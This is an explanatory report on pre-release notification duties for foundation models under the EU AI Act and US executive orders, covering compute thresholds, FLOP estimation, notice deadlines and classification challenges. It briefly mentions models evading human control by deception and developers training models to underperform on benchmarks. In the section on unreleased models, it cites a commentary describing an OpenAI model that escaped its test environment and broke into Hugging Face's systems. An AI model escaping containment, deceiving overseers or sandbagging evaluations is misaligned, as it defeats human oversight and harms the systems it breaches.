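# Pre-Release Notification Duties for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act and US Executive Orders

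## What a pre-release notification duty is

A pre-release notification duty requires the developer of an AI model to tell a government about the model before the public can use it. The developer may have to report how much computing power the training takes, who holds the finished model, how the company guards it, or how the model performed in safety tests. The European Union has such a duty in its AI Act, a regulation that the European Commission's overview *AI Act* calls the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. The United States created one in October 2023 through an executive order, a president's instruction to federal agencies, and ended it in January 2025 when a new president revoked the order. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can let federal agencies examine some models early.

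### The models and what the laws call them

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that people can use or adapt for many tasks. The models behind general chatbots are familiar examples. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn a user's question into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

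Many developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Users send text through a website or a programming interface and get text back. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving the weights to vetted researchers before the public.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes what follows once a developer publishes a model's weights. People can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own data, with much less money and skill than they would need to build a new one. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a neglected language, but it can also remove the developer's safeguards. The developer also loses control of the model, because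 people who already have the weights can pass them on even if a hosting site deletes its copy. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party who could take the file down. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, which is useful for a hospital with confidential records but leaves nobody in a position to watch for misuse.

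Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which regulators count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. The guidelines concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It is practical, though, because it is a single number that developers can estimate before a large training run begins, since they have to allocate the computers in advance. Both the AI Act and the 2023 US order used a compute figure as a trigger, and the US figure was ten times higher for most models.

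The laws use their own terms for these models, and the terms do not match exactly. The AI Act's term, "general-purpose AI model", is close to "foundation model". It means a model of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their products. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. The Act also defines a subset called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models, which includes models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and any that the Commission designates as equivalent. The standard moves as the field advances, so the Commission does not tie it to a fixed level of ability.

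The American definitions focus on dangerous capabilities. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order that created the US duty, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control by deception. The definition also covers a model that someone could easily modify to do such things, and safeguards on the released version do not exempt a model.

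The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model," for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A model that was highly capable in biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore have been a dual-use foundation model in 2024, and could be a systemic-risk model in Europe today, without being a covered frontier model.

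In the EU, the duty to notify falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free, so a free download can qualify. Providers that release a model openly get some relief from the Act's transparency requirements, but under *Recital 104*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, that relief does not extend to systemic-risk models.

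### Notification, access and licensing

Notification means that the developer gives the government information and carries on with its work. Access goes further, because officials can use the model and test it themselves. Licensing means that the developer may not release the model until an official approves, so it is the only one of the three under which a release is blocked if the government does nothing.

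*Article 52* of the EU AI Act, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's website, requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The article contains no waiting period or approval step, so a notice does not itself suspend a release.

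It also sets no minimum gap between notice and release. The two weeks run from when the provider meets the condition or knows that it will. Notice normally comes before release because providers plan their compute in advance and, under the Commission's guidelines, should estimate it before the main training run. A provider that unexpectedly met the condition days before a launch might still meet the two-week deadline by sending notice after the launch, though it would also have to satisfy the requirement to notify "without delay".

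The Commission has stronger tools, which it can use whether or not a provider has sent a notice. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, can request access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Officials must take a separate step to use each of these powers. The AI Office says its first choice is to talk with providers about compliance.

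The 2023 US order also called for notification, but in much more detail. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require ongoing reports from developers, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The reporting provision did not require a company to hand over the model or wait for an answer.

Under the 2026 order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The same section states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the section to impose such a requirement, but the wording does not bind Congress or a later president.

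The NTIA's 2024 report is advice, so it belongs to none of these types. In its summary, *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency advised against restricting open weights "at this time" and recommended monitoring the risks. The full report mentions pre-release licensing as something the government might consider if it had significant evidence of risk. Neither the EU nor the United States has made government approval a general condition of releasing a model under the instruments described here.

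### Why governments want to know early

One reason for a notification duty is that a company can train a powerful model in a data centre without any outward sign that a regulator could detect. The 2023 US executive order therefore required companies to report planned training as well as finished models, and to say who owned and possessed the weights. They also had to report how they protected the weights, because a thief who copies the weights has the model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too, so that the government could learn where such training was possible.

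Early knowledge also gives defenders time. A model that is good at finding software flaws will help attackers once they can use it, but it can help the people who fix those flaws if they get it first. This is the main idea of the 2026 order. Developers and the government are to jointly choose trusted partners, who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order also provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and it names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better tools.

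The NTIA urged the government to track a longer lead time, which it called the "policymaking runway", between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open-weight models catching up. On that view, information about a closed model helps even officials who worry only about open ones, because it gives some warning of what anyone may soon be able to download.

Notification also gives authorities a chance to check a developer's safety work before a release that cannot be undone. *Recital 112* of the AI Act gives this reason, explaining that notice lets the AI Office anticipate which systemic-risk models are coming and lets providers start talking to it early. The recital adds that this is especially important for planned open-source releases, because the measures needed to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out afterwards. The NTIA started from a more permissive position but reached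 much the same view. It concluded that restrictions on open-weight models work best before a capability has appeared in one of them, since it may be impossible to remove that capability from circulation later.

This argument is much weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the company can still add safeguards or cut off a user after launch. The Commission's guidelines specifically call for a European notice to include a compute estimate and an account of how the provider arrived at it. An official can learn from this that a model deserves attention, but very little about whether it is safe. Any check has to come from the conversation that follows or from the Commission's other powers.

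### The basic objections

Critics usually object first that notification is a burden, but how much of one depends on what the government asks for. Estimating compute to two significant figures is a small task for a company that can afford to train a systemic-risk model. A provider that wants to argue that its model presents no systemic risk has more work to do, because it must supply evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. Those obligations, which include continuous risk assessment and cybersecurity, account for most of the cost in Europe, rather than the notice itself. The NTIA's warning of "substantial burdens" on open-weight developers was about limits on access to models and pre-release licensing, and the same case is hard to make against a short report.

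Leakage of secrets is a more serious worry, and it grows with the amount of information and access that officials have. A competitor could learn something about the scale of a project from a compute figure. A description of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them, and access to an unreleased model exposes the product itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised developers considering the American scheme to assess how much access they would give and what safeguards would apply during the early-access period. The 2026 order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but it leaves their content to the agencies. In Europe, the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and protect trade secrets when doing so.

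Other critics fear that giving notice will come to mean asking for permission. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether the federal government might use the timetable for early-access review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. They also pointed out that, because the threshold is classified, officials have some room to widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Linklaters, another law firm, advised that developers may not learn where the threshold lies until the government has made its decision, and that a president can easily revise an executive order. The scheme may therefore not stay voluntary.

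The worry is reasonable, but the United States has so far moved in the opposite direction, revoking a compulsory reporting duty and later introducing a voluntary scheme. In the EU, the law that introduced the notification duty also gave the Commission the power to restrict or recall a model. Providers there have to judge how readily the Commission will use it.

### The main dates

The European dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes the Digital Omnibus made to the Act. The revocation date comes from the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and the date given for the NTIA's report is the date of the fact sheet announcing it (NTIA, 2024). The European duty was binding for a year before the Commission could enforce it. Providers of models already on the market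 when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

| Date | Event | Consequence for notice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | The Commerce Department must require reports on dual-use foundation models |
| 30 July 2024 | The NTIA publishes its report on open weights | The agency advises monitoring, without restrictions for now |
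| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | The duty to notify does not apply yet |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | The US reporting duty loses the order behind it |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models begin to apply | Providers must notify the Commission of systemic-risk models |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Agencies have 60 days to design voluntary early access |
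| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify |

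## How training compute triggers the duty

### The thresholds

In the EU, a provider normally has to notify the Commission when the compute used to train its model exceeds, or is going to exceed, 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model above this threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a systemic-risk model. A provider that disputes the presumption must supply the evidence. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission has to act first by designating it as a systemic-risk model.

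The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that can amend details of a law without reopening the whole text. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper on regulating the computation that models use to answer questions, lists the 10^25 threshold as in force.

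The European Commission uses a lower threshold, which does not trigger a duty to notify, to identify the wider class of general-purpose AI models. It generally puts a model in that class if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this number because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data.

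In the US, *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report on any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The biological threshold was a hundred times lower than the European one. The provision gives no reason for the lower threshold, although the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model lists help with biological weapons among its first examples. Both thresholds counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not have avoided them by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

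The American figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions, which the Secretary then had to update regularly. The section that set the figures gave companies no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold was harmless. The June 2026 order instead relies on a classified threshold for cyber capability.

### What counts towards the total

A developer usually trains a model in several rounds, so it needs to know which rounds' compute to add up. In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says that providers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with the following inclusions and exceptions.

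| Compute spent on | Counted? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Both change the model's weights directly |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Synthetic data are training examples written by a model; discarded examples count too |
| Training any existing weights that the provider merges or builds in | Yes | The provider adds the compute behind the weights it reuses |
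| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Providers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, one |
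| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | A reward model scores another model's answers during training |

Under the rule on discarded examples, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. This can greatly increase the total in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, because generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

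Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which drew on a pool of outside experts while the AI Office was preparing the guidelines. They recommended excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because making such data is more like assembling a dataset than training a model. One widely used dataset contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into those. But the Act's recitals expressly mention synthetic data generation, and the Commission exempted it only where the data is publicly accessible.

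The Commission counts all training that the same provider does after release toward a model's total compute, so a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold through an update. It therefore expects providers below the threshold to keep tracking their totals.

### Two ways to estimate it

The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, gives a figure accurate to within 30%. The annex describes two.

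The architecture-based method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. Erben and colleagues explain that the six comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

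Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the general US one. A provider releasing this model in Europe today would have to notify the Commission, while the 2023 order's compute test would not have covered it. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut is about 6% too low. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, they advise counting only the active parameters.

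The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they run, in seconds. H is the peak number of operations that each chip can perform per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips actually achieve. Suppose that a company runs 16,000 chips for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. The Commission's own example for Nvidia's H100 chip uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which gives:

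16,000 × (6.05 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The run is hypothetical, although Meta did use 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. At this rate, the company would cross the EU threshold after about 18 days and the US threshold after six months.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, and across that range the same run could total anywhere from 1.9 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's paper on a family of models built by continual learning, applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of training and estimates about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model. The estimate uses utilisation rates measured on the smaller model and is about 2.2 times what a flat 30% rate would have given. The difference had no legal effect because the total was only about a twentieth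 of the systemic-risk threshold.

Near the threshold, the difference between the two methods could decide whether a provider sends a notice. Erben and colleagues found that the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models. They recommended that providers report both figures and take the geometric mean, partly because a large gap would alert officials to possible undercounting. The Commission lets providers choose one method and asks them to document their assumptions. With a 30% margin of error, a provider could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 when the true total is nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

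### How many models are above the lines

The latest list from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, dates from mid-2025 and contains 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The models come from American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, France's Mistral, and several Chinese developers. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out.

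Far fewer models have passed 10^26, the former US threshold. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labels the Claude entry speculative. It separately gives Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

The real numbers in December 2026 are almost certainly higher. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, counted an average of about two new models a month above 10^25 during 2024. If that pace had merely continued, the total would now be approaching 70. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

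Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute only roughly, because many developers no longer publish the parameter counts or hardware records needed to calculate it. Where both are missing, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gives no estimate for several important models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A notice to the Commission contains the provider's own estimate, so even a very short notice gives officials information that the best public database lacks.

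### How well compute stands in for capability

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but can only run benchmarks afterwards. Erben and colleagues point out that benchmark scores depend on how testers phrase their questions, and that a developer can train a model to underperform. Compute is also easier for outsiders to check, because cloud companies keep records of who used how many chips and for how long.

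The compute threshold also excludes most small developers because of the cost of reaching it. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, while Epoch AI puts the cost of models at this scale in the tens of millions. Most university groups can't afford either sum. But according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so a fixed compute threshold reaches less wealthy companies every year.

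There is good evidence that training compute and capability are linked as a broad trend. Across 231 language models, those with larger training runs were generally better at predicting the next token, which is what pre-training teaches. Compute also gives some indication of average performance across many benchmarks, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task. That makes it less useful to a regulator concerned with a single ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

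In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, had already set out his view of how governments should use these thresholds. In a separate paper that year, he and Leonie Koessler argued that compute was, for now, the most suitable metric for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny, but that regulators should not decide on safety measures from compute alone.

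The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024. In Erben and colleagues' summary, she said that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that neither the EU nor the US threshold has a clear scientific justification. She also said that fixed thresholds would quickly go out of date.

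Other research supports much of this. Developers keep getting more from the same compute by using cleaner data and better training methods. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Models had previously needed some 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on that test. The small models did not acquire the broad reasoning ability of large ones, though, so the result is better evidence about single skills than about general capability.

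Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that rival companies had made. Those companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to find better training methods, and under the Commission's rules this exploratory research does not count towards any model's compute total.

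Much of the variation in capability among models with similar compute now comes from what developers do after pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that these models' benchmark scores vary substantially because their developers use very different post-training methods. Reinforcement learning is one such method. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mainly to improve reasoning, and got a disproportionately large gain. The Commission's rules count post-training compute but give it the same weight as any other compute, so a stage that transforms a model's capabilities may add little to the total.

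Distillation creates a wider gap, because the rules leave out the compute used to train the parent model. A company could spend 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then use its answers to train a much smaller one. It would have to count the compute used to generate those answers if it kept them private, but the smaller model's total could still be well below 10^25 FLOP while retaining much of the parent's ability. The exclusion is understandable because a developer may not know how much compute went into another company's model, but that reason does not apply when the developer trained the parent itself.

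Neither the AI Act's threshold nor the 2023 order's covered the computation a model uses when it answers a question. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before replying, and a user can also have a model make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* raises the possibility that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when answering. The paper also draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list three other ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

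Epoch AI's data suggest that extra computation at the time of use has a large effect on capabilities. Its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models also go through more reinforcement learning, which could contribute to the difference. Erben and colleagues consider computation at the time of use outside the scope of a threshold for developers because it takes place downstream. That is hard to accept when developers train a product to reason at length and sell it on that basis.

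Their broader reply to Hooker is more persuasive. They would use a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any one time, and they do not think it can track a fixed level of capability over the years. If a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can still designate it. On this basis they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, because 10^25 already covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

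Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on what the regulator wants from it. A regulator with few staff who wants to see what is coming should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, which they have done about fivefold a year since 2020. One who wants to hear about every model that reaches a given level of ability would have to keep lowering it, since a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP will later take less, and would soon have hundreds of notices to read. Raising the threshold would also limit the number of notices only temporarily. Epoch AI's median projection has more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030.

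A crude compute threshold is easier to defend when it triggers only a duty to notify than when it triggers a licensing requirement. If it catches an unremarkable model, the developer files a short report and officials can then look at better evidence. The 2023 US order came closer to this approach, although its reports were longer. In the EU, crossing 10^25 floating-point operations also brings the more demanding obligations for systemic-risk models, so an unnecessary classification matters more. Failing to catch a capable model is harder to correct. A model that stays below the threshold through distillation or heavy computation at the time of use may reach the public without any notice, and the Commission would have to learn of it some other way before designating it.

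## The European notice, its two-week deadline and the right to contest it

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 52 allows a provider two weeks to submit its notice, starting either when the model's training passes 10^25 FLOP or when it becomes known that it will. These events can be weeks or months apart, because a company plans a large training run well before most of the computation is done.

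### When the two weeks begin

The earlier event matters because, as *Recital 112* points out, a company that plans its compute in advance can know before training ends that the model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add that a provider whose initial estimate is above the threshold should send its notice within two weeks, even if training has not begun.

The hypothetical run from the previous section, which uses 16,000 chips for 70 days, shows how much the deadline's starting point matters. Suppose the company settles its plan and estimate 30 days before training begins.

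| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −30 | The company settles its plan and estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| −16 | Last day for the notice if knowledge starts the clock |
| 0 | Training begins |
| About 18 | Training passes 10^25 FLOP |
| About 32 | Last day for the notice if crossing starts the clock |
| 70 | Training ends |

Under the Commission's reading, the deadline is earlier, 16 days before training begins. A company that waited for the run to pass the threshold and then took its full two weeks would be 48 days late. Even a company that finished its estimate on the day training began would have to send the notice by day 14, about four days before the run reached 10^25 FLOP.

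The difference can shrink on a larger cluster. With 100,000 of the same chips, the run would pass the threshold in about three days, so a two-week deadline counted from the crossing would fall around day 17. The two readings would then differ mainly by how long before training the company knew its plans.

A provider could argue that the word "or" in Article 52 allows it to wait for the later event, but the argument is weak. If a provider could always wait for the crossing, the words about knowledge would have no effect. The provider must in any case act "without delay", so two weeks is the outer limit. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that chose the later date would be taking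 a legal risk to gain a few weeks.

The meaning of "knowing" is less clear. Under the guidelines, a provider should give notice if it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the condition, which does not require certainty. In its FAQ, the European Commission asks more simply whether the provider "knows" that the model will exceed the threshold. Both tests give the same result for the run in the table because it is planned at nearly four times the threshold. They could give different results for a company that plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP and expects to add more training if the early results are good.

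If a company planned to train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decided on day 40 to add reinforcement learning that would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the two-week deadline would run from that decision, not from the day the added training crossed the threshold.

The notification duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission expected any provider that was then training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model for later release to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August.

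### New versions and unreleased models

The European Commission ties the notice to a training run rather than a product launch. It interprets every version that the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider markets it as a new one. A company that has notified the Commission of a model could therefore improve it with months of further training and release the result under a new name without sending a second notice under Article 52.

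The Commission chose this broad definition because it found no good boundary between a minor update and a new model. The definition gives providers legal certainty but makes the notice less useful as a warning. Post-training can greatly improve a model with little extra compute, as the previous section described. Officials notified before the original run would have to learn of that improvement through their other dealings with the provider.

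The same interpretation prolongs the transition for models on the market before August 2025. The Commission accepts that their grace period, which ends in August 2027, may still cover a current "release". Outsiders often cannot tell whether it does, because that can depend on unpublished training details.

Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) (roughly, "When 'unreleased AI models' come into the law's view"), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that two definitions in the Act together leave a gap for models that a company never intends to release. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and the definition of a provider refers to someone who places a model on the market. The commentary's main example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging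 Face, which hosts AI models. The model was in internal testing and, according to the commentary, OpenAI had no plan to release it.

The Commission has good grounds for applying the notification duty before release to models headed for the market. It counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, and its *General FAQ* describes the duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A notice before training would make no sense if the duty began only at launch.

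The duty to notify may not cover every model used only internally. The European Commission treats internal use as placing on the market at least where the model is essential for a product or service offered to others in the EU, or where it affects the rights of people there. A company that used an unreleased model only to help its own researchers in California could plausibly argue that neither condition applies. It would have to notify the Commission if it later decided to sell the model in Europe, but that would be too late for the early warning that recital 112 describes.

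### What the notice contains and who sees it

Article 52 requires the notice to show that the model meets the condition. For the compute threshold, the European Commission asks for the estimate and the method behind it, including any approximations made where the provider lacked precise information. For the run in the table, a provider could report 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, name the hardware-based method, and list the number of chips, the planned duration, the peak speed and the assumed 40% utilisation.

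The guidelines do not list a release date, a safety evaluation or an account of the model's abilities among the notice's required contents, and most of these would not exist before training. The Commission instead encourages informal cooperation during training, especially from providers of systemic-risk models, and expects them to report proactively after that.

Providers at first sent their notices by email. Sorbonne University's copy of the Commission's 2025 web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, directs them to a dedicated AI Office mailbox. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* now directs providers to submit documents through EU SEND, a platform meant to keep them confidential and protect them from tampering. An authorised representative in the EU can do this for the provider. A company based outside the EU needs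 one before it places its model on the market, but the notice may be due well before then, so the company may have to file the first document itself.

Article 52 provides for a public list of models but not for publishing the notices. The European Commission says it will keep data from its supervision of providers confidential under Article 78, to protect intellectual property, trade secrets and public security.

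### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A provider can argue in its notice that a model above the threshold should not count as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 allows this "exceptionally", based on the model's specific characteristics, and requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments.

The most direct argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models, which the provider has to support with benchmark results or forecasts. Before training, the forecasts can come from scaling analyses, which use the results of smaller training runs to predict those of a larger one. In its guidelines, the European Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability:

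- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the amount of training data, and how the provider selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output, the expected use of tools, and the length of text the model can take in at once

Officials then decide whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with poor forecast scores would have a much better case than the company in the table, whose training run used nearly four times the threshold compute.

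The right to contest the classification partly makes up for the threshold's age. Several models have now passed 10^26 FLOP, so a model trained with a tenth of that compute could be well behind the best and still fall under the presumption. Contesting can have much the same effect as raising the threshold, but each provider has to prove its own case.

The comparison is also awkward to make early. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", so a provider that notifies before training has to compare a forecast of its own model with models that rivals have already finished. By the time its model is ready, rivals may have built better ones, and a model that was forecast to be among the most advanced may be ordinary.

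Article 52 refers to arguments presented with the notification, but the European Commission says that it may also consider new information that a provider sends once it becomes available. Its decision can take account of uncertainty in the forecasts and set conditions for a future reassessment. A provider could therefore make a preliminary case before training and add actual benchmark results months later.

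A provider can also argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk for some other reason, though the guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed. They rule out arguments that rely on existing or planned safeguards, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risk that the safeguards are meant to reduce. The provider can count those safeguards towards its duty to mitigate risk, but they do not change the classification.

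Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues more fundamentally in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act builds uncertainty about these models into the law instead of resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. A memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, likewise observes that the Commission declined to give an exhaustive method for determining systemic risk. The criticism is strongest here, where a provider has to prove that its model falls outside a class whose boundary moves with every new release by a competitor. A fixed boundary would be easier to apply, but it would soon have the same problem as the compute threshold.

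### While the Commission decides

Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's obligations. According to the European Commission, if it rejects the provider's arguments, those obligations apply from the moment the model meets the compute threshold, which is about day 18 in the table. A provider that sent its notice and arguments on day −16 would give the Commission 34 days to respond before the further duties began.

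Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If officials intend to reject the provider's arguments, the guidelines require them to send it a draft of the decision, let it respond and give it access to its file. The final decision must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. These steps protect the provider but take time, and it has to comply in the meantime. Providers therefore have no incentive to file a weak challenge just to gain a delay, but one with a strong case may do much of the work before learning that it was unnecessary.

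If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model loses its systemic-risk status from the moment the provider learns of the decision, not retroactively. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. For example, a provider that succeeded by forecasting modest benchmark results would have to notify again if later training made the model far more capable than predicted.

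### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a systemic-risk model on its own authority in two situations, which have different consequences.

If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the Commission may designate the model as soon as it becomes aware of the model. The provider's obligations then date back to the moment the model met the condition, and the provider can also be fined for failing to notify.

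In the other case, the model is below the compute threshold but has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider had no duty to notify, so its obligations begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for this second kind of designation. They include the model's parameter count, dataset size, training compute, input and output types, results in capability evaluations and number of users. According to the European Commission, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. The annex is therefore better suited than the threshold to AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. The Commission can update the criteria by delegated act.

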